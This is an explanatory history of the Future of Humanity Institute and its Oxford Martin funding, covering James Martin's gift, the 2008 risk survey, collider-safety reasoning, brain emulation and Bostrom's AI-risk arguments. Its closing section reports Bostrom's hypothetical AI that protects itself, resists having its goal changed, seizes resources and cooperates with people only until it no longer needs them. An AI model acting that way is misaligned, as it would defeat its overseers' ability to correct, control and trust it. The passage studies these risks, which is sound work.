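# James Martin's endowment, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology

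## To 2005: James Martin, his gift to Oxford and the founding of the institute

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British author and lecturer on computing. In 2005 he gave the University of Oxford the money to found the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School ("the School"). A small part of the gift paid to set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in April 2024. In 2011 the School began to fund a second group under Bostrom, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Both groups worked on humanity's long-term prospects, and from about 2011 increasingly on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

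That work uses two terms throughout, existential risk and superintelligence. An existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore count, even if most people survived it. The wider term, global catastrophic risk, means a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Bostrom was writing on both subjects before FHI existed. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1998 paper called "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and a 2002 paper on existential risks.

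### Martin's career

Martin grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch in Leicestershire, the only child of a clerical worker, and won a scholarship to Oxford, where he studied physics in the 1950s. He went to work for IBM, and in the 1960s joined the company's in-house "university" in New York, where he became fascinated by the idea of linking computers over a telecommunications network. He told The Independent for *The $100 man* (2011) that he took a year off from IBM in 1977 to lecture executives on the coming computer revolution, earned a million dollars, and left to run five-day seminars at several thousand dollars a head. The seminars helped sell his books, of which he wrote 104, and the books helped sell his videos.

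The best known is *The Wired Society*, which came out in 1977 or 1978 (accounts differ), earned a Pulitzer nomination and forecast the spread of personal computers and the rise of the internet. His record was good, though uneven. The Independent's reporter read another of his books from 1977 and found predictions of home working, shopping by screen and portable telephones, as well as mines on the Moon and fashionable wristwatches made in orbit. Martin told Newman (2010), in *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, that he had no crystal ball and simply followed the facts to their logical next steps. He also reasoned about machine intelligence by extending a trend.

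By his own account, Martin turned from computing to the fate of civilisation on the morning after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He was in Hong Kong to address several thousand executives, and had spent the night rewriting his talk around the news from New York. When he pressed the silent audience for a question, somebody asked about licence management in a new IBM operating system. Martin decided to leave the details of the industry behind. He interviewed 70 or 80 scientists and public figures, and in 2006 published *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, which served as a manifesto for the work he was funding at Oxford.

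### His views on machines, enhancement and survival

Martin (2007) condensed the book into a list in *The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century*. The list begins with the state of the planet, poverty and population. The singularity is twelfth, existential risk thirteenth and transhumanism fourteenth.

Martin used "the singularity" to mean a chain reaction in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a better one, and the improvement accelerates. He expected this "decades from now", and he expected the resulting intelligence to differ in kind from human intelligence. The idea was not new to him. A synopsis of his *After the Internet: Alien Intelligence* (2000) describes self-replicating artificial intelligence making computers hard for their own makers to comprehend. In *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (2006), he contrasted human intelligence,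 which is broad and rather shallow, with machine intelligence that is "very narrow but can be miles deep", a line quoted in the Publishers Weekly review. Such narrow intelligence differs from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires breadth. The chain reaction is much closer to Bostrom's concept, and Martin told Newman in 2010 that he subscribed to that theory.

Martin and Bostrom agreed that machines would probably overtake people and that this would be dangerous if nobody prepared for it. Martin wrote that humanity would need technical controls to make its machines "act in our best interests", but he left open what the controls might be. Bostrom had already devised an example of how things could go wrong without them, the "paperclip maximiser", which Ough (2025) retells in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. Somebody asks a powerful AI that can improve itself to raise the output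 of a paperclip factory, and it pursues that goal until it has turned the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip plants. The harm comes from the goal the AI was given, not from malice or a malfunction. Martin put more emphasis on speed, on people "overwhelmed by accelerating change", and he seems to have thought the problem manageable. His interview with Danaylov (2011), in *James Martin*, a podcast on the singularity, is titled "We Can Control Accelerating Technology".

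In an article built around an interview with Martin, Newman wrote that FHI's staff were trying to ensure that any superintelligent machine would have a "friendly goal system". The phrase sums up the concern behind the paperclip problem. But Newman used it in her own account of FHI's work and did not attribute it to Martin, so it is weak evidence that he had taken up the argument himself.

Martin defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom did. For Martin it was a risk that could "terminate Homo sapiens", and his example was the release of a genetically modified pathogen. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Hour* gave humanity, in Martin's paraphrase, only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century. He did not list AI as an existential risk. The disasters he described most vividly fell short of extinction. He told The Independent that if the world carried on as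 usual, the middle of the century might bring a "giga-famine", his word for a famine that kills more than a billion people. That would be an unprecedented global catastrophe, but not an existential one in Bostrom's sense unless the survivors could never recover.

Martin was the more hopeful of the two, at least in public. Danaylov's *James Martin* summarises a 2012 interview with the Oxford physiologist Denis Noble, in which Martin insisted that humanity would survive the century. The open question, he said, was whether it would be a century of disasters and near extinction or the start of a new civilisation. The abstract of his lecture *The Meaning of the 21st Century* opens with Rees's odds and argues that people already have the minds and tools to deal with these problems but have lacked awareness and will. BookBrowse's *The Meaning of the 21st Century* quotes the Kirkus reviewer, who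 found an outlook that "sometimes verges on Pollyanna territory".

Martin's and Bostrom's views were closest on human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise human capacities above the normal range. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and transhumanists favour extensive enhancement. Martin thought the twenty-first century was the first in which people could radically change human beings. He looked forward to longer lives, faster learning and brains linked directly to supercomputers, and he expected these changes to produce a civilisation far more advanced than today's. He also warned that people might lose some of the qualities that now seem human, and that extreme differences would open between those who had the technology and those who did not.

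Martin was most willing to give dates when he talked about work. In June 2005 he told Garner (2005), in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, that people would be working less in 20 years' time, as automation and competition from India and China took their jobs. Five years later he told Newman that within 30 years machines would do 80 per cent of present jobs better and more cheaply than people. He predicted either mass unemployment or a great deal of leisure, along with a small class of highly trained specialists on very high salaries and a widening gap between rich and poor. Newman pointed out that the age of leisure social scientists had promised in the 1960s had not arrived.

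Martin did not estimate in the 2007 list or these newspaper interviews how likely it was that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. He also did not discuss whether a more intelligent machine would tend to have better goals, a question that later occupied Bostrom. His clearest reason for paying academics to think about the future was more general, and it appears in the last of the 17 challenges, the gap between skill and wisdom. He thought technology was racing ahead while society's best brains were too busy with immediate problems to ask where it was going.

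### The gift and the School

Martin had talked to Harvard, Yale and Stanford. He concluded that at an American university the project would become just a technology project, while at Oxford scientists and philosophers spoke to one another. He discussed the idea with John Hood in Bermuda, where Martin lived. Hood later became Oxford's vice-chancellor and acted on it at once. According to Garner, the meeting took place three years before the launch, so in about 2002.

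Newspapers and officials have given different figures for the 2005 gift. Garner reported an endowment of £60 million, and Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, gave the same sum as $100 million. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, from the European Union's research news service, CORDIS, described an indefinite endowment of £3 million a year. The two descriptions probably refer to the same money, since £3 million is five per cent of £60 million, a plausible yearly income from a fund of that size. Newman's figure of £66 million is $100 million at roughly the 2010 exchange rate. Ough writes of more than £70 million, which matches neither conversion, and does not break the figure down. The $100 million figure is the most consistent, and it is the one the School itself has used.

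In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin made a second commitment of up to $50 million, on condition that other donors match it within a year. According to the Oxford Martin School, 30 donors did so, and the combined $100 million went to 19 new research projects, from vaccine design to the future of cities. Newman put the minimum donation at $1 million. The donors included the financier George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, formerly of the private equity firm Apax. Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* also names Beecroft. Later statements that Martin gave Oxford $150 million include both this pledge and the original gift.

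The School had no real building of its own at first; an Oxford press officer called it "a virtual school in a way". A director, a small staff and about ten fellows formed its hub, and its research institutes were scattered across the university. Most of the institutes had three years of funding, awarded on the basis of a project outline.

One of them, the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, was older than the School and is easy to confuse with it. It started in 2004 at the Saïd Business School, according to IFTF's *Reinventing the future at Oxford*, a visitor's account from a Californian forecasting organisation. Martin had promised it £670,000 a year, which Times Higher Education thought might pass £1 million in 20 years. When the School opened, the university folded the Institute into it, exempted the Institute from the three-year limit and gave it the job of drawing together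 the other institutes' work. Bostrom held a fellowship at the Institute in 2005 and 2006. His CV also lists him as director of FHI from 2005, so for a time he held posts in two bodies that Martin funded.

### How FHI came to be included

Bostrom had come to Oxford in 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy. Ough, who interviewed him for the book, reports that Bostrom already knew of Martin and learned of the planned gift from Julian Savulescu, another young Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. This account rests on interviews given some twenty years later, but it is specific and nobody appears to dispute it.

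The better-known story, part of FHI lore, is that Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism at a dinner and left him "blown away", in the words of an unnamed FHI veteran. Oxford liked to seat donors beside interesting academics. Bostrom cannot recall which dinner happened when, and he told Ough that there was no single turning point. Martin had died long before Ough wrote. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also tells the story, but it is Ough's own earlier magazine version and adds no second witness. Such a dinner may well have taken place, but it could explain only FHI's share of the money, because Martin and Hood had discussed the School before Bostrom reached Oxford.

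That share was enough for only a few people for three years. When CORDIS announced the School in July 2005, it gave three examples of institutes, on the mind, ageing and environmental change, and FHI was not among them.

On its first web page, still under construction, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It set out four research programmes:

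- **Global catastrophic risks.** The biggest threats to human survival, how probable they are, what methods could be used to study them, and whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce them.
- **Maximizing human potential.** How science and medicine could improve cognition, healthy lifespan, mood and reproductive choice, and how to tell whether an intervention will make a life better.
- **Ethics and public perception of human enhancement.** What people think of such changes, which biases shape their judgements, and what follows for policy.
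- **The impacts of future technologies and human transformation.** The long-term effects of radical technologies and of changing human nature, together with some philosophical puzzles, such as the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.

Artificial intelligence appears only once on the page, in the fourth programme, as one of two examples of a radical technology. The other is molecular manufacturing, or building objects molecule by molecule. Two of the four programmes concern human enhancement, and Bostrom presented all four as background missing from debates in bioethics. A donor who read the page in 2005 would have thought he was paying mainly for work on risk and human enhancement.

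Extinction, enhancement and transforming technologies also appear on Martin's own list. This overlap doesn't establish that he set the agenda, since influence could have run either way. Martin's book came out a year after FHI began, Bostrom had been publishing on these subjects since the 1990s, and Martin interviewed him for the film of the book.

### Martin and the institute, 2005 to 2013

The film is the best-documented link between the two men. *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, narrated by the actor Michael Douglas, includes interviews with Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, as Danaylov noted after watching it. Ough dates the film to 2006. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed the Bostrom interview on its website, with Martin as the interviewer and transhumanism, human extinction scenarios and future technologies as the topics.

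The remaining evidence is mostly colleagues' recollections. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, wrote its closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He recalls that Martin spoke up for FHI whenever he came to Oxford and followed its research with particular attention. He thinks Martin's role "cannot be overstated", since ordinary academic funders prefer topics with prestige and a track record, and FHI began with neither. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and he does not say whom Martin lobbied or what came of it. His point about funders is easier to accept because it does not depend on memories of Martin.

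It is harder to establish how often Martin saw FHI's researchers. Ian Goldin, then the School's director, described him in the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933 - 2013* (2013) as "intimately involved with the School and our many programmes", but obituaries tend to be generous, and Goldin was speaking of some thirty institutes. *James Martin's death* (2013), a notice on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a personal note from someone who had met him only "a couple of times" but was sure that without him "there would have been no FHI". These accounts suggest that Martin was an interested patron who came to Oxford from time to time, and they don't describe him choosing projects or reading drafts.

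In about 2011 FHI moved to larger rooms in Littlegate House, its office building in central Oxford. The researchers lined the central room with whiteboards, did much of their collective thinking there, and called it the James Martin Room. Martin gave his last major speech at the Global Future 2045 congress in New York in mid-June 2013. *Oxford Martin School founder and GF2045 keynote speaker James Martin dies* (Tobe, 2013) reported that he treated rampant technological change as both a problem and a benefit. He died on 24 June, aged 79. A kayaker found his body in the water near Hamilton Harbour in Bermuda, and The Independent reported that the police saw nothing suspicious. FHI's staff hung a picture of him in the James Martin Room.

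## 2005 to 2010: catastrophic risk research under the first grant

### A small grant and how FHI stretched it

The School extended FHI's original three-year grant, and Sandberg puts the total at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Over seven years that is a little under £200,000 a year, about a sixteenth of the annual £3 million that Martin's endowment was supposed to yield. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Ough notes that staff had to accept temporary contracts. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, direct funding ended in 2012.

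Most of the School's institutes studied a specific topic, but FHI's job was to look further ahead than the others, for problems that cut across their work. Goldin, the School's director, expected each institute not only to produce good papers but also to answer the "so what?" question of how its research could change anything in the world. The School was willing to support policy outreach by institutes that could answer it.

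Bostrom did a lot of advisory work. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case the University of Oxford submitted to the national assessment of research, lists his clients and hosts. In 2009 he advised the consulting firm Booz Allen and a Royal Society meeting on biomedical risk, and in 2010 a US State Department forum, the insurer Amlin and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. He also sat on a World Economic Forum council that later proposed an international mechanism for spotting and preventing catastrophic risks. Universities write such cases to show their research in the best light, yet this one mostly lists invitations and interviews and doesn't identify a law or a budget that changed because of FHI. The most tangible result was that Amlin liked the advice enough to put £900,000 into joint research a few years later.

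FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement and had little to do with catastrophe. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008. FHI and its neighbour in Littlegate House, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, took the part on cognitive enhancement, which covers memory, attention and other mental abilities. In one of the best-known papers from these years, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test". Under this test, someone who objects to both raising and lowering human intelligence needs to explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the status quo.

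The researchers delivered the work the EU had paid for and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance FHI's mission. Hiring suffered too, because outside members of the philosophy faculty sat on the appointment panels and candidates needed a record those members could recognise.

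Someone at FHI made the same complaint on LessWrong, blaming the "dispersion" of the work on a lack of unrestricted money because "we have to chase academic funding pots". The comment was partly an appeal to private donors not to hold the scattered output against the institute, so its writer had a reason to blame the funding. Two of FHI's four founding programmes were also about enhancement, and Bostrom would surely have worked on it anyway. Scarce money probably explains the amount of enhancement work and its conventional form better than it explains the choice of subject. By 2010 the staff were winding this work down because they had decided that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risk or AI.

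In November 2006 FHI started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and thinking about the future. The blog cost very little but was some of FHI's most influential work. It later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, and LessWrong also grew out of it.

### The 2008 conference and its survey

In the mid-2000s there was no discipline devoted to threats to humanity, and volcanologists, arms-control experts and AI theorists rarely had a reason to meet. Bostrom brought such people together in Oxford for the Global Catastrophic Risks conference, held from 17 to 20 July 2008. The participants included Joseph Cirincione, who ran a foundation working against nuclear proliferation, the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI.

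Bostrom and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a book of the same name, which came out that year. Its chapters cover natural catastrophes, nuclear war, biological weapons, terrorism, global warming, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse. According to the conference website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword. James Martin liked to quote Rees's estimate that humanity had even odds of survival.

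During the conference, the organisers passed round an informal questionnaire. It asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
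| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The AI row is unusual because its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors. For natural pandemics, the first median is a hundred times the second. The survey also looks dated, since respondents rated nanotechnology weapons as dangerous as superintelligence.

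None of these numbers is much use as a forecast. The 19 per cent is best read as a record of what an early, self-selected group believed, since people who attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe are likely to rate the danger higher than colleagues who do not. The report gives no total for the number of respondents and no breakdown by field. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though they recognised that some might have meant zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more probable after reading a list of the ways it could happen.

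### When the argument itself may be wrong

At the conference, Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed the fear that its new Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one.

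Three FHI researchers doubted that anyone could be entitled to such confidence. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out, a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

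The vertical bar means "given". The first term covers the case where the argument holds, and the second covers the case where it contains a serious flaw.

A report might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in a million. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would still give about one in a million, because once the calculated risk is far smaller than the risk from error, lowering it further barely changes the total.

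Ord and colleagues based their guess that one argument in a thousand is flawed on research on retractions in biomedical journals, which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The guess may be too high, since physics may be more reliable than biomedicine, but a paper can also be wrong without anyone retracting it.

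They divided the possible errors into three kinds, and took an example of each from history:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
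- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

An influential 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the risk.

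For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from the number of deaths a society might accept and worked out how low the probability of disaster would have to be. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the entire population, then 6.5 billion. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They saw no good reason to assume it was so low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. They praised a paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings for layering several arguments, so that if one failed the next would still hold. Independent arguments of this kind are the best way to reduce the risk that comes from a flawed argument.

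They also answered the objection that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They accepted that their own paper might be wrong, but even if there were a 90 per cent chance that it was, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

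The formula is correct because it follows from the axioms of probability. The weak point is the last quantity, the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admitted they could hardly estimate. A flawed safety argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous, so this chance could be far lower than the one in a thousand they used in their worked example. At one in a billion, the alarming result disappears. Their case is much stronger as a reason for safety reports to address this number than as evidence that the LHC was dangerous.

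### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

The American accelerator's safety case also contained an error. The case rested partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark objected in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often others perish. They used the ages of planets to derive a bound that avoids this problem, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

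*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied the idea to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards. People can't find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, and the "shadow" is this unobservable region of history. Suppose a giant eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity's ancestors have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of every 100 such worlds, humanity's ancestors survive in 55, of which 50 had no eruption and five had one. Someone who estimated the risk from that record would put it at about 9 per cent instead of 50, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. A simpler version of the model had appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

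Thomas (2024), however, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that long survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, because a species on a dangerous planet would probably have died out. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but they are also more likely to live where that rate is low. Thomas calculates that these two effects cancel over a long record, so the observed frequency is a reasonable guide to the true rate. He assumes that people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute. If he is right, FHI's warning holds for someone who already knows the true risk and wants to predict what survivors will see, but it doesn't justify raising estimates drawn from the geological record.

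### Whole brain emulation

FHI's most detailed technical work of the period was on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building software that reproduces its function. The technology didn't exist, so the institute invited neuroscientists, microscopists and computing experts to Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007 to work out what it would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*.

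The plan for emulating a brain has three stages. Technicians preserve a brain, slice it and image the slices. Software then traces the neurons and their connections and builds a database of them. Finally, a computer runs the model, attached to a simulated body and surroundings. This would require knowing what the parts are and how each affects its neighbours, but not how the whole brain produces thought. The plan assumes that details stop mattering below some scale, and emulation is infeasible if they matter at every scale.

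The roadmap distinguishes 11 levels of detail, from large functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Most workshop participants thought success would require a level between 4 and 6.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons, connections and firing | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
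| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 to 2087 |

The years are estimates of when enough processing power would become affordable. The earlier date in each pair follows the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one follows the trend for ordinary machines. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the slower trend, meeting that date would require a billion-dollar project. They estimated that this budget would bring the date forward by 19 years, to about 2049.

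After a follow-up workshop in 2023, Sandberg wrote that many of the roadmap's blue-sky visions had become practical reality. That is true of some of the tools, but emulation itself has progressed more slowly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a review based on a year's research, Schons finds no model of any animal with all the components an emulation needs. The best fruit fly model, from 2024, uses the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons and reproduces feeding and grooming, but its makers silenced most of the brain to achieve this. Researchers have modelled only regions of the mouse brain.

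In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron perhaps a tenth to a fifth of its real connections, so the result was more a feat of computing than an emulation of a particular person's brain.

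Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. They were right about scanning, but Schons now sees the shortage of biological data, including recordings of living neurons' activity, as the chief problem. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate's brain, but nobody has recorded more than half the neurons of even a tiny worm at once.

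Brain mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full wiring diagram of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons thinks that new microscopy, coloured protein labels and AI tracing software could now produce the diagram in about five years for $100 million. He expects a human brain emulation within the next few decades, which is close to the roadmap's forecast.

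The roadmap also named artificial intelligence as a technology that might overtake emulation. Schons took up the subject hoping that copying human thought and behaviour into AI models would make them safer, but he has since become less sure because AI is developing so quickly.

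## 2011 to 2015: AI research under the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology

### The second grant

In August 2010 the School approved a new research programme on the social effects of transformative technologies. The Oxford Martin School's *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010) named Bostrom and the computer scientist Bill Roscoe as directors and the physicist David Deutsch as senior adviser. The programme would first study the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risk. The School contributed £1.2 million and a private donor added £225,000. Over three years, the School's share comes to £400,000 a year, about twice the annual rate of FHI's first grant.

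The sources disagree about the dates. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the Programme began in 2011 and the grant ended in 2015. Sandberg also gives 2011 as the start, but dates the £1.2 million to 2012 to 2014. Bostrom's CV gives 2011 to 2014 for both the grant and his time as director. The most likely explanation is that the School committed the money in 2011 and the Programme spent most of it later, since it was still advertising for researchers in the spring of 2012. Some contracts may have run into 2015. In *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the School says it funded FHI until 2015. This can be right only if it counts the Programme, because direct funding had stopped in 2012.

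The Programme's stated aim was to "usefully predict and analyse" the course of transformative technologies over the next 30 to 50 years, and to work out how society should prepare for them. It planned to study some in detail, including machine superintelligence, and others more broadly, such as synthetic biology and surveillance.

In practice the Programme was barely separate from FHI. Bostrom directed both, both worked in Littlegate House, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also managed the Programme. In January 2012 Sandberg forwarded one of its job advertisements, *Oxford - Postdoc Research Fellowship*, to a transhumanist mailing list. The holder would research the risks and foundations of machine intelligence rather than build AI applications. Daniel Dewey took the three-year post, which was named after the technology investor Alexander Tamas. A second advertisement, *James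 Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, was for someone to study the social and economic effects of new technology. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised conferences on AI, also joined because of the Programme.

Because the Institute and the Programme had so much in common, it is hard to say which papers the second grant paid for. The best guide is the School's publication list, which includes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a study of famous AI predictions, papers on existential risk and the "unilateralist's curse", and Carl Frey's work on jobs. The list is broad enough to include papers on patents and on Deutsch's constructor theory, a proposal about fundamental physics. But it omits an expert survey that was clearly part of the Programme, since the survey invitation said the results would be posted on the Programme's website. It also omits Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent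 Will". Bostrom listed the School among his affiliations in that paper, but he thanked only colleagues and referees in the acknowledgements, so the paper may owe as much to the first grant.

### A chapter that became a book

Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, before the Programme existed. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book. Sandberg recalls that the problem of self-improving machines turned out to be much deeper than expected. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and its members wrote their own papers on related problems.

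In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first on AI, and circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* among the participants. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind. In December 2012 FHI hosted the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and followed it with a meeting on AGI's impacts and risks. In September 2013 it hosted the Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote.

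Bostrom found readers for his drafts and people to survey at these meetings. At the 2011 conference, 35 participants filled in a questionnaire, and their median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Many of the 2012 participants answered a larger survey, and the 2013 audience commented on it.

### Why an intelligent machine might be dangerous

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two claims about what a very intelligent machine might want. Both depend on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else.

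The first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is useful whatever the end. A machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay would count them better if it could plan better, but planning better would not change its goal. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

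The thesis is a claim about what is possible and does not cover how likely each possibility is. A superintelligence that cared about human welfare is also possible, but Bostrom thought one that counted grains of sand would probably be easier to build.

Some philosophers would object that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them will be moved to act on them. A superintelligence would then discover that it ought to treat people well, and would do so. Bostrom replied that this might be true of a fully rational agent, but a highly intelligent one could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about future pain if it will happen on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could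 still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

The reply saves the thesis by defining intelligence narrowly. A critic can still argue that a mind that excels in virtually every domain would also excel at ethics, but would need to explain why moral ability must accompany the other abilities. The narrow definition is also the relevant one for safety, because skill at planning is enough to make a machine powerful.

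Bostrom's second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. Some of a machine's behaviour might therefore be predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything. He built on earlier work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro on basic "AI drives".

A machine whose only final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible would have a reason to protect itself, even without an instinct for survival, because it will calculate more decimals if it keeps running. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a different goal, since it would then calculate fewer. Greater intelligence and better technology would speed up the work, and more matter and energy would let it build more computers, so it would have a reason to acquire all of these even without a desire for power.

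A modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal was to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as checking had no downside and the AI had no better use for those resources.

There are exceptions here as well. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, and it might not bother to learn what a reliable adviser could tell it. Unlimited expansion is worthwhile only if technology makes resources easy to collect. Bostrom also admitted that powerful rivals would complicate the argument in ways nobody yet understood.

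Together the two claims imply that good behaviour may not last. The pi machine might cooperate with people while it needed them, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more decimals without them.

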